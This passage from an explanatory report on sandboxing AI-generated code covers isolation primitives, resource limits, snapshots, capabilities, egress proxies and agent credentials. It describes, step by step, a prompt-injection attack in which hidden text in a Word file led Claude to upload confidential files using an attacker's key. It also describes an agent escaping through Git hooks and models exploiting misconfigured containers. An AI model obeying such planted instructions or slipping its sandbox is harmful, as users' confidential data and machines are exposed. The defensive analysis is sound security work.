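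Better performance numbers for gVisor are hard to find. Its *Performance Guide* describes the Sentry's memory use as small and mostly fixed, and attributes most of the start-up time in its tests to Docker. But in the mailing-list thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), the gVisor developer Zach Koopmans wrote that the guide's measurements are about six years old and that the current default method, Systrap, performs much better than the one used then. Junior had measured disk access as five to six times faster under gVisor than in an ordinary container, which Koopmans took as a sign that something was wrong with the test.

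gVisor's compatibility is better documented. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 programming test cases in ordinary containers and under gVisor. In ordinary containers, 86.78% passed. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first, and 86.91% passed after the engineers fixed the problems they found. One fault made a terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Slower system calls also exposed existing time-of-check to time-of-use errors in build tools.

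gVisor matched ordinary containers less closely than the near-identical totals suggest. After the fixes, it scored three percentage points higher on one set of tests and almost one point lower on another. A sandbox can't make incorrect code correct, so the higher score must come from unreliable tests or differences in set-up. Tencent also reported results on the same tests it had used to fix gVisor. For programs outside those tests, the gap of 1.6 points before the fixes may be the better guide, although it is still small.

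### MicroVMs

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real computer, the host, and has its own kernel, the guest kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine without the older devices and features that make ordinary ones slow to start. The host runs a program called a virtual machine monitor, which sets up each virtual machine and imitates its devices. On Linux, the monitor relies on KVM, the part of the host kernel that controls the processor's virtualisation features.

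Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, is the standard example. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon developed the monitor for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run many customers' code on shared hardware. Its developers did not accept that they had to choose between virtual machines, which are secure but heavy, and containers, which are light but less secure. By 2020, Firecracker supported trillions of requests a month.

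The invoice request takes a longer route here:

1. Python makes the system call, and the guest kernel handles it completely. It looks up the path and checks permissions inside the microVM.
2. To read the contents, the guest kernel asks its virtual disk for certain blocks.
3. The processor hands control to the host, where Firecracker works out which bytes of a large disk-image file correspond to those blocks.
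4. Firecracker reads those bytes with a system call to the host kernel, which fetches them from the real disk.

The host kernel receives only a request for bytes at some position in the disk image, never the name `invoice-017.pdf`. This makes the interface very narrow, but someone must first copy the 400 invoices onto a virtual disk. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, points out that Firecracker offers the guest only such disks and no shared file system, and that the monitor itself may make only 24 kinds of system call.

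The processor enforces the boundary between guest and host by keeping their memory separate. Both sides still share the hardware, KVM and the monitor. To escape, a script would normally have to take over the guest kernel and then exploit a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor. An attacker who controlled the monitor would still be confined by the namespaces, resource limits and seccomp filter that Firecracker's "jailer" program applies to it.

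The gVisor project disputes that virtualisation hardware alone justifies the common ranking of microVMs above gVisor for security. It points out that code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that some virtual machine monitors run without a sandbox. Firecracker avoids much of this criticism because it emulates few devices and is confined by its jailer, but the criticism still applies to monitors with more features.

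*Firecracker* (2020), a summary of Amazon's paper, reports that the monitor adds about 3 MB of memory overhead per machine, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU, two monitors with more features. Firecracker's specification limits overhead to 5 MiB and start-up time to 125 milliseconds for a machine with two processors and 256 MiB of memory. According to Firecracker's project page from January 2026, automatic tests enforce these limits.

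The 5 MiB figure excludes the guest's own memory, and the 125-millisecond figure covers only the time until the guest starts its first process, before Python or any library has loaded. In *Boot & restore latency*, a benchmark from a small virtual-machine project, the kernel booted in 204 milliseconds, but a usable command line took 1.24 seconds. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, estimates that computation is 2–8% slower once the machine is running.

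Ordinary Linux programs run in a microVM, but Firecracker doesn't support direct access to graphics processors. A script that needed one for text recognition would have to run under another monitor, such as Cloud Hypervisor. The host must also offer virtualisation features, which many rented cloud machines lack because they are virtual machines themselves. Oracle notes that some of its virtual machines support nested virtualisation, which lets Firecracker run inside them. Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor partly because they considered microVMs possible only on physical servers, which slightly overstates the restriction.

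Kata Containers makes the same idea available to people who already use containers. It runs each pod, a small group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine with its own guest kernel (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*). Apple's Containerization framework, announced in 2025, gives each container on a Mac its own virtual machine, whereas Docker on a Mac runs all containers in a single virtual machine.

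### WebAssembly and JavaScript isolates

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that are executed by a language runtime rather than directly by the processor. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can compute inside its own block of memory and call functions that the host provides.

To open `invoice-017.pdf`, the program calls a host function for opening files. The runtime checks whether the program may open that path and, if so, makes the system call itself, which the host kernel handles as usual. If the host supplies no such function, the program has no way to request a file. This resembles the capabilities Hardy recommended after the Tymshare accident, since the program can use only what someone has given it.

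JavaScript isolates work similarly. An isolate is a separate instance of a JavaScript engine's memory, and one process can hold many. JavaScript itself has no command for opening files, so the program depends on functions from the host.

The runtime enforces the boundary by checking that the program stays inside its own memory. The program runs in the runtime's process, so a flaw in those checks could give it access to everything that process can reach. It therefore makes sense to put the runtime itself in a process sandbox.

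*Let's discuss sandbox isolation* rates WebAssembly as the fastest of the primitives to start, with minimal memory use, but the practical problem is compatibility. A Python script needs a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, together with every library that contains compiled code. The post originally called this approach not yet viable for arbitrary programs, but was revised to a softer view after Willison pointed out how far the work had come. Pyodide now supports Python with widely used data libraries such as NumPy and pandas. The bookkeeper's script could run this way if its PDF and text-recognition libraries were also available, but an agent that needs to install arbitrary Linux programs could not.

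### The five primitives compared

| Primitive | Enforced by | Still shared | What must fail | Start-up and memory | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host kernel | Host kernel | Host kernel, or the rules | Little more than the program alone | Any program that stays within the rules |
| Container | Host kernel, set up by a runtime | Host kernel | Host kernel, runtime or configuration | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds with a prepared environment; no reserved memory | Nearly all Linux programs |
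| gVisor | The Sentry, with the host kernel behind it | About 70 host system calls | The Sentry, then the host kernel | Similar to a container, plus a small fixed amount of memory | Most Linux programs; slow with heavy disk or network use |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Processor and KVM | Hardware, KVM and the monitor | Guest kernel, then monitor, KVM or processor | Up to 125 ms to the first process; up to 5 MiB plus the guest's own memory | Nearly all Linux programs; host needs virtualisation features |
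| WebAssembly or isolate | Language runtime | The runtime's process | The runtime | Very fast and small | Only code built for the runtime |

All five share the processor, so none fully prevents side channels, in which a program works out secrets from effects such as the timing of memory access. gVisor's documentation states that any code can exploit these, including code in a virtual machine, and that gVisor relies on the host's kernel and the processor's maker to defend against them.

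Isolation primitives can also be layered. Tencent's engineers value gVisor because it runs inside ordinary virtual machines. An attacker who escaped from gVisor would then still be inside the virtual machine. Layering helps most when the layers depend on different code. A second container inside the first adds little protection against a flaw in the kernel they share.

### Whether containers are enough for generated code

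Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and argues that the code it writes needs stronger isolation than a standard container, because a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Companies that sell microVMs agree. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* calls the microVM the only primitive that really isolates. Blaxel's *Running RL agents in secure sandboxes* quotes Firecracker's design document, which treats every virtual processor as if it were running malicious code.

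Others consider containers sufficient under certain conditions. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* calls Docker with a seccomp filter "probably fine" for code that its user wrote and reviewed, where the danger is accidental interference. For AI-generated code on machines that several customers share, it recommends gVisor or a microVM. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) says ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a local machine, but tests of models' hacking abilities need a whole system of defences. *NitroBox*, a 2026 conference paper on training agents, argues that training doesn't need features for keeping customers apart and that these features slow it down.

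Nobody in this dispute denies that containers share a kernel. The two sides assume different things about who can influence the code and what else is on the machine. A container is a reasonable choice if

- the machine holds nothing belonging to other customers,
- its owner keeps the kernel and the runtime up to date and avoids privileged mode, and
- nobody hostile can influence the code, or an escape would do little harm.

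Generated code often violates the last condition. The model wrote the invoice script after reading three suppliers' documents, and the bookkeeper probably hasn't reviewed it. The script is neither trusted code nor a stranger's program, so advice that covers only those two categories doesn't settle the case. The agent's own abilities also matter, because capable models in tests have found and exploited weaknesses in deliberately misconfigured containers, according to Rashidi's survey.

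People rank the primitives more confidently than the evidence supports. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against one another on a shared benchmark. The usual ranking is based mainly on how much code each boundary exposes, which is sensible but doesn't measure how often attackers get through.

For a service that runs thousands of customers' programs, the case for a separate kernel is strong, because one escape could expose every customer on the machine and the overhead of gVisor or Firecracker is now small compared with that risk. On the bookkeeper's laptop, any sandbox that excludes the mail and the tax records provides most of the benefit. Text hidden in an invoice would then have to lead the model to write a working attack on the kernel, instead of just making it read a file.

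### Limits on processor, memory and time

A script can do damage without crossing any boundary. For example, a badly written loop may freeze the laptop by loading every page of every invoice into memory at once.

Linux limits resources with control groups, or cgroups. A cgroup is a set of processes for which the kernel tracks and limits processor time, memory, disk traffic and the number of processes. Containers and gVisor both rely on cgroups. A microVM starts with a fixed number of virtual processors and a fixed amount of memory. Firecracker can also limit how much data each virtual disk or network device transfers per second.

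Podala Narasimha's sample configuration for generated code allows one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. That would probably be enough for the invoices if the script read them one at a time. If the script exceeds the memory limit, the kernel ends a process in its control group, possibly while the script is writing the spreadsheet. Writing to a temporary file and renaming it when it is complete avoids leaving a partial spreadsheet under the final name.

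The harness has to limit each script's elapsed time separately from its processor time, because a script that waits forever for a reply from a website uses almost no processor time. It should also limit the length of the whole session, because an agent that may run each command for ten minutes can still start hundreds of commands.

These limits protect the machine's availability but not its data, because deleting 400 invoices takes a fraction of a second and hardly any memory.

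### Disposable sessions

A sandbox that stays in use accumulates changes. A library the agent installs for one task may change how next month's script behaves. An attacker could also plant an altered Python library that every later script loads.

With disposable sessions, the harness creates a new sandbox for each task, copies in the invoices, runs the script, copies out the spreadsheet and deletes everything else. Every session starts from the same image, so much of the execution environment stays the same and results are easier to reproduce. Podala Narasimha recommends one sandbox per session because one user's session can contaminate another's when several users share a sandbox. Deletion doesn't affect anything that has already left the sandbox, such as a harmful file among the results. It also destroys evidence of what went wrong unless the harness keeps its logs elsewhere.

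This approach is practical only if new sandboxes start quickly. Training agents can require many sandboxes at each step, and *NitroBox* attributes a significant share of the training time to creating, using and resetting containers. Providers often keep a warm pool of sandboxes that are already running and waiting for work. Others start one virtual machine, install the software, save its state and make copies from it.

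Agent Sandbox provides disposable sessions for Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines. A program requests a sandbox from a warm pool, runs commands in it, reads their output and terminates it. The interface is the same whether the sandbox uses gVisor or Kata. According to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, an operator who has installed gVisor can switch a workload to it by adding one line to the configuration. The project's guide suggests gVisor where the host lacks virtualisation features, and Kata where each sandbox should have its own kernel behind a hardware boundary. In another of the project's examples, the program that trains an agent stays on a trusted machine and sends only the generated code to the sandbox.

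### Snapshots and rollback

Discarding a session also discards any useful work in it. A snapshot saves the state of a sandbox, and a rollback restores it. If an agent spends an hour correcting a bookkeeper's spreadsheet and its next script ruins the file, the bookkeeper can roll back to a snapshot taken before that script ran.

The saved state has to include both the files and the memory of running programs. Suppose a Python process has written 200 rows to a spreadsheet and keeps that count in memory, and a rollback restores only the files, to a point when the spreadsheet had 150 rows. The process will continue with row 201, leaving rows 151 to 200 empty. Many coding agents have this problem because they undo changes with Git, which restores files but not processes.

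Saving a sandbox's entire state is slow. When Dong and colleagues measured two sandbox systems based on virtual machines, E2B took an average of 1,072 milliseconds to save a state and 425 to restore one, and CubeSandbox took 840 and 644. Yet only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data had changed between two steps of an agent's work.

DeltaBox saves only the changes. It stores files in layers. To take a snapshot, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it, which receives all later changes. To roll back, it selects the layers that belonged to the earlier snapshot. For memory, it uses `fork`, a system call that duplicates a process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and the kernel copies a part of that memory only when one of the two processes changes it. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen as a restore point and writes a second copy to disk in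 the background.

DeltaBox takes a snapshot in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model's next reply. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has discarded the frozen duplicate to free memory. Programs with several threads also need the slower rollback, because `fork` copies only one thread of a process.

The experiments used agents that explore many possible solutions and keep returning to earlier points. An average run had 26.4 snapshots and 27.8 rollbacks, which would take E2B about

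26.4 × 1.072 + 27.8 × 0.425 ≈ 40 seconds,

while all of DeltaBox's rollbacks together take about 0.05 seconds. For the bookkeeper, who might roll back once, the difference is about a second and a half. DeltaBox matters mainly for this kind of search and for training. It also gives up some isolation for its speed, because the alternative paths run as separate processes in one virtual machine and share its kernel. Files outside the project folder that it manages don't return to their earlier state.

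A rollback also can't undo anything that has left the sandbox. If the script has emailed a supplier about a missing invoice number, the email stays in the supplier's inbox, and the restored program, which has no record of sending it, may send it again. Dong and colleagues consider this harmless for requests that can safely run twice, such as downloading a library. For others, such as writing to an outside database, they recommend getting the outside service to cooperate, compensating with a later action, or holding the output back. The bookkeeper's harness could queue all outgoing emails and send them only after the bookkeeper has accepted the spreadsheet.

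## Granting access to files, networks and credentials

A completely sealed sandbox would protect the bookkeeper's laptop, but the script could not read the invoices and the bookkeeper could not receive the spreadsheet. Every useful sandbox therefore has deliberate openings, and data can leave through them even when the isolation works. Anthropic reports that the virtual machines, system-call filters and gVisor in its products have been dependable, but that a proxy it wrote itself to control network access failed.

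After a year of running an agent with access to live cloud systems, two Microsoft engineers describe a tradeoff in granting access in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system by hand. If the agent has permanent credentials, it can work alone, but a mistake or an attack can do more damage. The engineers put the controls in the software around the agent, because an agent that can reach a control could bypass it with a single tool call.

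### Least privilege and capabilities

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Podala Narasimha applies this principle to agents and calls it "least agency". Each type of task gets the smallest workable set of tools, operations and objects, with read-only access where possible. An agent that makes a spreadsheet today and sends payment reminders tomorrow would have different permissions each day.

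User accounts are a poor way to limit what a program can access, because a program normally gets all the permissions of the account it runs under, a problem called ambient authority. Capabilities, which Hardy preferred after the Tymshare accident, work better because each one allows a program to perform one kind of operation on one object. A script given only a capability to read `invoice-017.pdf` can't open the tax return, even though both files belong to the bookkeeper.

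*AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes signed tokens as capabilities for agents. Each token has 13 fields, including the agent, the action, the resource, the expiry time and a budget of calls. For the invoices, a token might let the bookkeeper's agent make up to 400 calls to read the November folder within the next hour. Any service can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. Before each call, a gateway also checks that the token is still valid, that some budget remains, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the request matches the action and resource.

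An agent can pass on part of its authority to a helper. If the first token allows *d* further delegations, a token derived from it must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

The helper could therefore get 12 reads for ten minutes, to deal with the scanned invoices, but never permission to write. The chain of helpers must end, because *d* falls at every step. These conditions compare a token only with the one it came from, so an agent could still give ten helpers 400 reads each. To prevent that, the gateway would also have to count the total reads.

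Allowlists fit the principle of least privilege better than denylists because they permit only the listed actions, while a denylist permits everything it doesn't list. Rashidi describes a study, ShellSieve, that collected 1,709 denylists of commands from GitHub, used a language model to propose ways around them, and tested the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Forgetting an entry on an allowlist makes a task fail, so the mistake is soon found, but a gap in a denylist can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

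Few users have such precise controls. Rashidi also cites YoloFS, whose developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions.

### Folders, modes and links

Mounting a folder makes it appear inside the sandbox while its contents stay on the host. Cowork mounts the folder that the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, and code inside its virtual machine can access nothing else on the host. Claude Code's sandbox is looser. According to Anthropic, commands can generally read files, but they can write only in the project folder and need permission to use the network. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. A script inside it could still read a private file such as a tax return, so keeping that file secret depends on the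 network restriction.

A folder mounted in Cowork can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode prevents a faulty script from deleting the invoices, but a script that can write to a file can usually still erase its contents. The original invoices should therefore be read-only, and the spreadsheet should go in a separate, writable folder.

A check on file paths can fail because of symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file somewhere else. Suppose the harness allows access to `/books/invoices`, and that folder contains a link called `march.pdf` that points to `/books/tax/return.pdf`. A check that looks only at the link's path could let the agent open the tax return.

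1. The script requests `/books/invoices/march.pdf`.
2. The harness compares this path with the allowed folder, finds that it lies inside, and approves the request.
3. The kernel follows the link and opens the tax return.

Anthropic warns that the harness has to resolve links before it checks the path. It would then refuse a link to `/books/tax/return.pdf`, which is outside the allowed folder. Another process could still change the link between the check and the read, so the harness should open the file first, check which file it opened, and read from that open file.

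Links are most dangerous when a program with wider access follows them. Inside a virtual machine that contains only the invoices, a link to the tax return points to a file that isn't there. But a script could leave the link in the output folder, and the harness might follow it later with the bookkeeper's full permissions.

An agent can also use a writable folder to get harmful code out of the sandbox. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) gives an example from Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in microVMs and share the project folder with the host. Git can run programs called hooks whenever a developer saves a version of the project. An agent could write a hook into the shared folder, and Git would later run it on the developer's machine, outside the microVM and with the developer's permissions. The usual command for reviewing changes doesn't show hooks. The post recommends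 treating the folder like a contribution from a stranger and having the agent work on a separate branch that the developer reviews before merging.

### Refusing connections by default

Egress control limits what a program may send over the network and to whom. The safest starting point is to refuse every connection except the few that the task needs. Podala Narasimha recommends giving most sandboxes for generated code no outside access. If a task needs the internet, a person should approve the access first, and the traffic should go through a proxy that inspects it. The rules have to name hosts, such as `example.com`, because their IP addresses change.

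In Docker Sandboxes, all web requests go through a proxy, a program on the host that relays traffic. Encryption would normally hide the contents of these requests from the proxy, so the proxy decrypts each request, reads which server it is for, applies the rules, and opens a new encrypted connection to that server. Programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's connection because the sandbox trusts its certificate. The proxy also handles name lookups, since a script could otherwise send out data by hiding it in the names it looks up. Other kinds of connection need a rule for the exact address and port, and Docker blocks some of them completely.

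Users choose one of three policies. "Open" allows everything except certain ranges of addresses, such as private networks. "Balanced" blocks everything by default except common development sites, and "Locked Down" blocks everything the user hasn't listed. Even "Locked Down" filters only by domain, so if the list includes `github.com`, an agent can read documentation there but can also publish a file of passwords. Docker acknowledges another gap, domain fronting, in which a request names an allowed site but a delivery network shared by many sites routes it to a different one.

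### How Cowork sent files to an approved address

On 14 January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to nearly all domains but allowed `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Claude. The attack had five steps:

1. The user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property files, including loan estimates.
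2. The user uploads a Word document that appears to contain instructions for analysing such files. It also contains hidden instructions in white 1-point text, with the lines squeezed almost on top of one another.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of this document.
4. The hidden text tells Claude to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file storage with `curl`, a command that sends web requests. The text includes an API key that belongs to the attacker.
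5. Anthropic's server stores the file in the account that the key belongs to. The attacker can then open that account and question Claude about the file.

Cowork never asked for approval. The stolen file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, but this was a demonstration in which PromptArmor played both victim and attacker. The test used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, with a malicious software guide, Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records, although it resists injections better. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

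As designed, the proxy found `api.anthropic.com` on the allowlist and forwarded the request. Anthropic couldn't simply remove the address from the list, because Cowork can't work without it. Uploads to the user's account and to the attacker's account go to that same address and differ only in the key, which the proxy didn't examine. Cowork also kept the user's own credentials out of the virtual machine, but this didn't prevent the upload because the attacker had supplied a key.

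Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to its API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for its session, so it rejects requests with the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data on the sender's behalf. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this token check themselves, because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. However, a script that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to get around the proxy, because the proxy runs inside it.

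Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now prefers to think of each entry as a capability grant. If *D* is the list of allowed domains and *F*(*d*) is the set of everything a program can do at domain *d*, the list grants

⋃ *F*(*d*), for all *d* in *D*.

A short list of allowed domains can therefore grant a lot of access. In this case, allowing `api.anthropic.com` let a program store a file in the account of anyone whose key came with the request. An entry is risky if an outsider could later read what a program sends there, as with code-hosting sites, chat services and shared notebooks. A safer rule would specify the operation and the account as well as the domain.

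### Keys that never enter the sandbox

An API key works for anybody who has it. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs, and that agents carry them across many tools and networks. Attackers can also steal keys from memory. Docker's post describes how, on 19 March 2026, attackers replaced 76 of the 77 version tags of a component of Trivy, a security scanner. For about 12 hours, automated build systems that used those versions ran code that searched their memory for passwords and cloud keys and sent what it found to the attackers.

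A credential broker keeps the keys outside the sandbox and attaches them to permitted requests, such as a request for the bookkeeper's invoices from an online accounting service.

1. The script sends a request for an invoice, without a key.
2. The broker, running outside the sandbox, checks the request against its rules.
3. If the rules allow it, the broker adds the key and forwards the request.
4. The broker returns the invoice to the script.

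Docker Sandboxes work this way, with the keys in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The script and the model never receive the keys, so they cannot reveal them. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, there would have been no file of cloud keys to read. Access through the broker also ends with the session, whereas a stolen key works from anywhere until somebody cancels it.

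A broker doesn't prevent misuse during the session. If it adds the key to every request for the accounting service, and the key can approve payments, then text hidden in an invoice could make the agent approve one without the attacker ever seeing the key. The broker is then a confused deputy, because it applies its authority to any request the sandbox sends.

The broker's rules therefore need to be narrower than the key's permissions. Podala Narasimha wants a gateway to check the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name. In one of his sample policies, an agent may change the number of running copies of a program but may not reduce it to zero. A rule for the accounting service could let the agent read invoices and draft payments, and leave approval to the bookkeeper. The broker also has to reject any key that comes from inside the sandbox. If it only adds a key where one is missing,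 an attacker can supply their own, as in the attack on Cowork.

### Whose identity the agent uses

If the agent logs in to the accounting service with the bookkeeper's password, the service can't tell the agent from the bookkeeper. Its records will show that the bookkeeper made a payment even if a hidden instruction caused the agent to make it. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it.

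OAuth, a widely used standard, already lets people give a program access to an account without giving it their password. The user approves the program, and the program receives a token with limited permissions. An extension called token exchange can turn the user's token into a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. In Podala Narasimha's design, a service then allows only what both may do:

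*R* = *R*(user) ∩ *R*(agent).

An agent can be limited to actions that both it and its user are permitted to take. Suppose a bookkeeper may read and pay invoices for two clients, and the firm's agent may read invoices for all 50 clients but pay none. When the agent works for the bookkeeper, it can only read those two clients' invoices. The bookkeeper can't use it to look at the other 48 clients' invoices, and a hidden instruction can't make it pay anyone. This rule doesn't prevent harmful actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take. For example, an instruction hidden in one client's invoice could still make the agent read the other client's invoices.

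| | Impersonating the user | Own identity with a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Everything the user can do | Only what both user and agent may do |
| Records | Name only the user | Name both |
| Ending access | The user changes the password | The service revokes the token |
| If someone steals the credential | The thief can act as the user | The thief has limited permissions until the token expires |

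NIST lists further standards that narrow this access. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs both to use it. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request a specific permission instead of a broad category of permissions.

Signed tokens are hard to revoke because a service can verify one quickly without contacting the issuer, and the signature doesn't show whether the issuer has since withdrawn it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two remedies. The issuer can make every token expire after about five minutes, which limits how long a stolen token works but means that an agent running for an hour needs at least 12 of them. Alternatively, each service can check the token against a published record of valid ones. Revocation then takes effect sooner, but the record must be available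 and up to date.

Cowork's virtual machine uses a session token that has reduced permissions and can be revoked without affecting the user's login. Anthropic has not decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

NIST is working on agent identity and authorization but has not yet produced a guideline. It opened the discussion in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), asking among other things whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate solutions. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST offers a summary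 of the responses and still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to use for AI.) A post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

General guidance on tokens is more developed. In September 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed recommendations for federal cloud systems on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026). Companies can therefore build delegated access for their own agents from existing standards. NIST considers consumer services a harder case, because a shop or bank may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

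### Permissions that outlast their purpose

An agent may need a permission for only part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named after the access that an agent keeps once the subtask that justified it has ended. The paper presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws such access.

A person first writes a contract for the task. It lists the permissions the agent starts with, the extra ones it may request, the events that end them, and the actions that are always forbidden. In one example, the agent must add a time limit to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test, and later needs a second source file.

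1. The agent requests access to the second file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted operations.
2. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
3. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handle.
4. If the agent tries to use the old handle, PORTICO refuses.

Only a trusted event affects the permission, such as a test that PORTICO itself ran or a decision by a person. A statement from the model that the subtask is finished has no effect. If it did, text hidden in a file could cause the model to extend its own access.

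Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same moments but never cancelled them. In ten runs where the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask ended, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. This shows that the mechanism works, but the result follows almost directly from the design. PORTICO's main tests recorded no forbidden actions, but this is also weak evidence, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden.

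In 37 coding scenarios with five runs each, agents completed 97% of runs with a fixed allowlist, 87% with PORTICO, and 21% when they had only their starting permissions and couldn't request more. Letting agents request access recovered most of the work that their starting permissions alone would have prevented. In a supplementary set of 42 runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when they kept their permissions for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to ask for it again. Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is at least visible, while excess access isn't. Writing the contracts also takes time, which the study didn't measure.

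Withdrawing access doesn't remove what the agent has already read. If the text of a confidential file is in the prompt, cancelling the permission to read the file won't stop the model from repeating it. Setting permissions to expire is therefore more useful for permissions to write, send or pay than for permissions to read.

### The smallest workable grant for the invoices

The bookkeeper's task needs very little access, assuming that the harness runs outside the sandbox and only the generated script runs inside it.

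| Item | What the grant allows |
|---|---|
| Invoices | Read the 400 listed PDFs in a read-only folder |
| Output | Create files in one new, empty folder |
| Software | Run Python with fixed versions of a PDF library, a text-recognition program and a spreadsheet library |
| Model's tools | Read sample invoices, save a script, run it in the sandbox |
| Network | No connections from the sandbox |
| Credentials | None |
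| Duration | Ten minutes per run, and one hour in total |

The script needs no network connection because the harness handles all communication with the model, so the sandbox doesn't need the kind of allowlist entry that let files leak from Cowork. The model's provider still receives the text of the sample invoices and anything the script prints.

The list of tools matters as much as the sandbox, because the model can use any tool the harness offers, including tools that run outside the sandbox. If a sample invoice contains a hidden instruction, the model will read it and could send out the invoice data in a web search, as the agent in Notion did. This grant therefore excludes search, email and every other tool that could reach an outsider.

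In the original run, the agent discovered only after running its first script that 12 invoices needed text recognition. If the sandbox lacks text-recognition software, the agent can request it by name but shouldn't get a network connection to download it. The harness can install an approved version in a new sandbox without the invoices, disconnect that sandbox from the network, and only then mount the invoice folder. This way, no generated script has access to both the invoices and the internet.

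When the script finishes, the harness checks that `invoices.xlsx` is an ordinary file and not a link, then copies out only that file. It then deletes the sandbox, and the grant ends even if the hour isn't over.

A somewhat larger task may need only one more grant of access. If the agent needs to convert currencies, the harness can download the exchange rates and place them in the read-only folder. If the invoices are in the online accounting service, a broker can attach a delegated token that lets the agent read the November folder for an hour. A limit of 420 downloads would cover all 400 invoices and leave 20 for retries.

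## Documents, web pages and software made by generated code

After the harness deletes the sandbox, `invoices.xlsx` remains on the laptop. The bookkeeper opens it in Excel and emails it to an accountant, who opens it on another machine. A sandbox protects the machine that produces a file, but not the machines that open it later. Any code in the file runs outside the sandbox, with the permissions of whoever opens it.

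### How an agent makes a file

An `.xlsx` file is a compressed folder of files in XML, a structured text format, and a small error in the structure can prevent Excel from opening it. A model therefore writes a program that calls a document library to produce the correct structure, instead of writing the spreadsheet directly. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* describes a private computer environment in which Claude writes and runs such programs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude now lets users edit Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDFs* lists turning invoices into Excel sheets with calculations as one use.

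For the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, the process has five steps:

1. **Write.** The model writes a Python script that uses openpyxl, a common spreadsheet library. The script fills in the supplier, date, number and total of each invoice and adds a formula that sums the totals.
2. **Run.** The harness runs the script in the sandbox.
3. **Inspect.** A second program reopens the file, counts the rows and looks for empty cells. openpyxl stores formulas without calculating them, so the agent has to open the file in a program such as LibreOffice to find out whether the sum works. It can also convert the sheet to an image and check whether a column is too narrow for its numbers.
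4. **Repair.** The model corrects the script, not the finished spreadsheet, and the harness runs it again.
5. **Export.** The harness copies the finished file out of the sandbox.

Filling in a PDF form works similarly. According to Anthropic, Claude could already read PDFs but had trouble changing them, so the company wrote a PDF skill. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them. One script in the PDF skill lists a form's fields. Claude can run it without reading the script or the PDF into its context, then use the field names in a program that fills in the form.

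The script and the spreadsheet need separate checks. A harmless script can produce a harmful spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet's contents come from the suppliers.

### Files that run when somebody opens them

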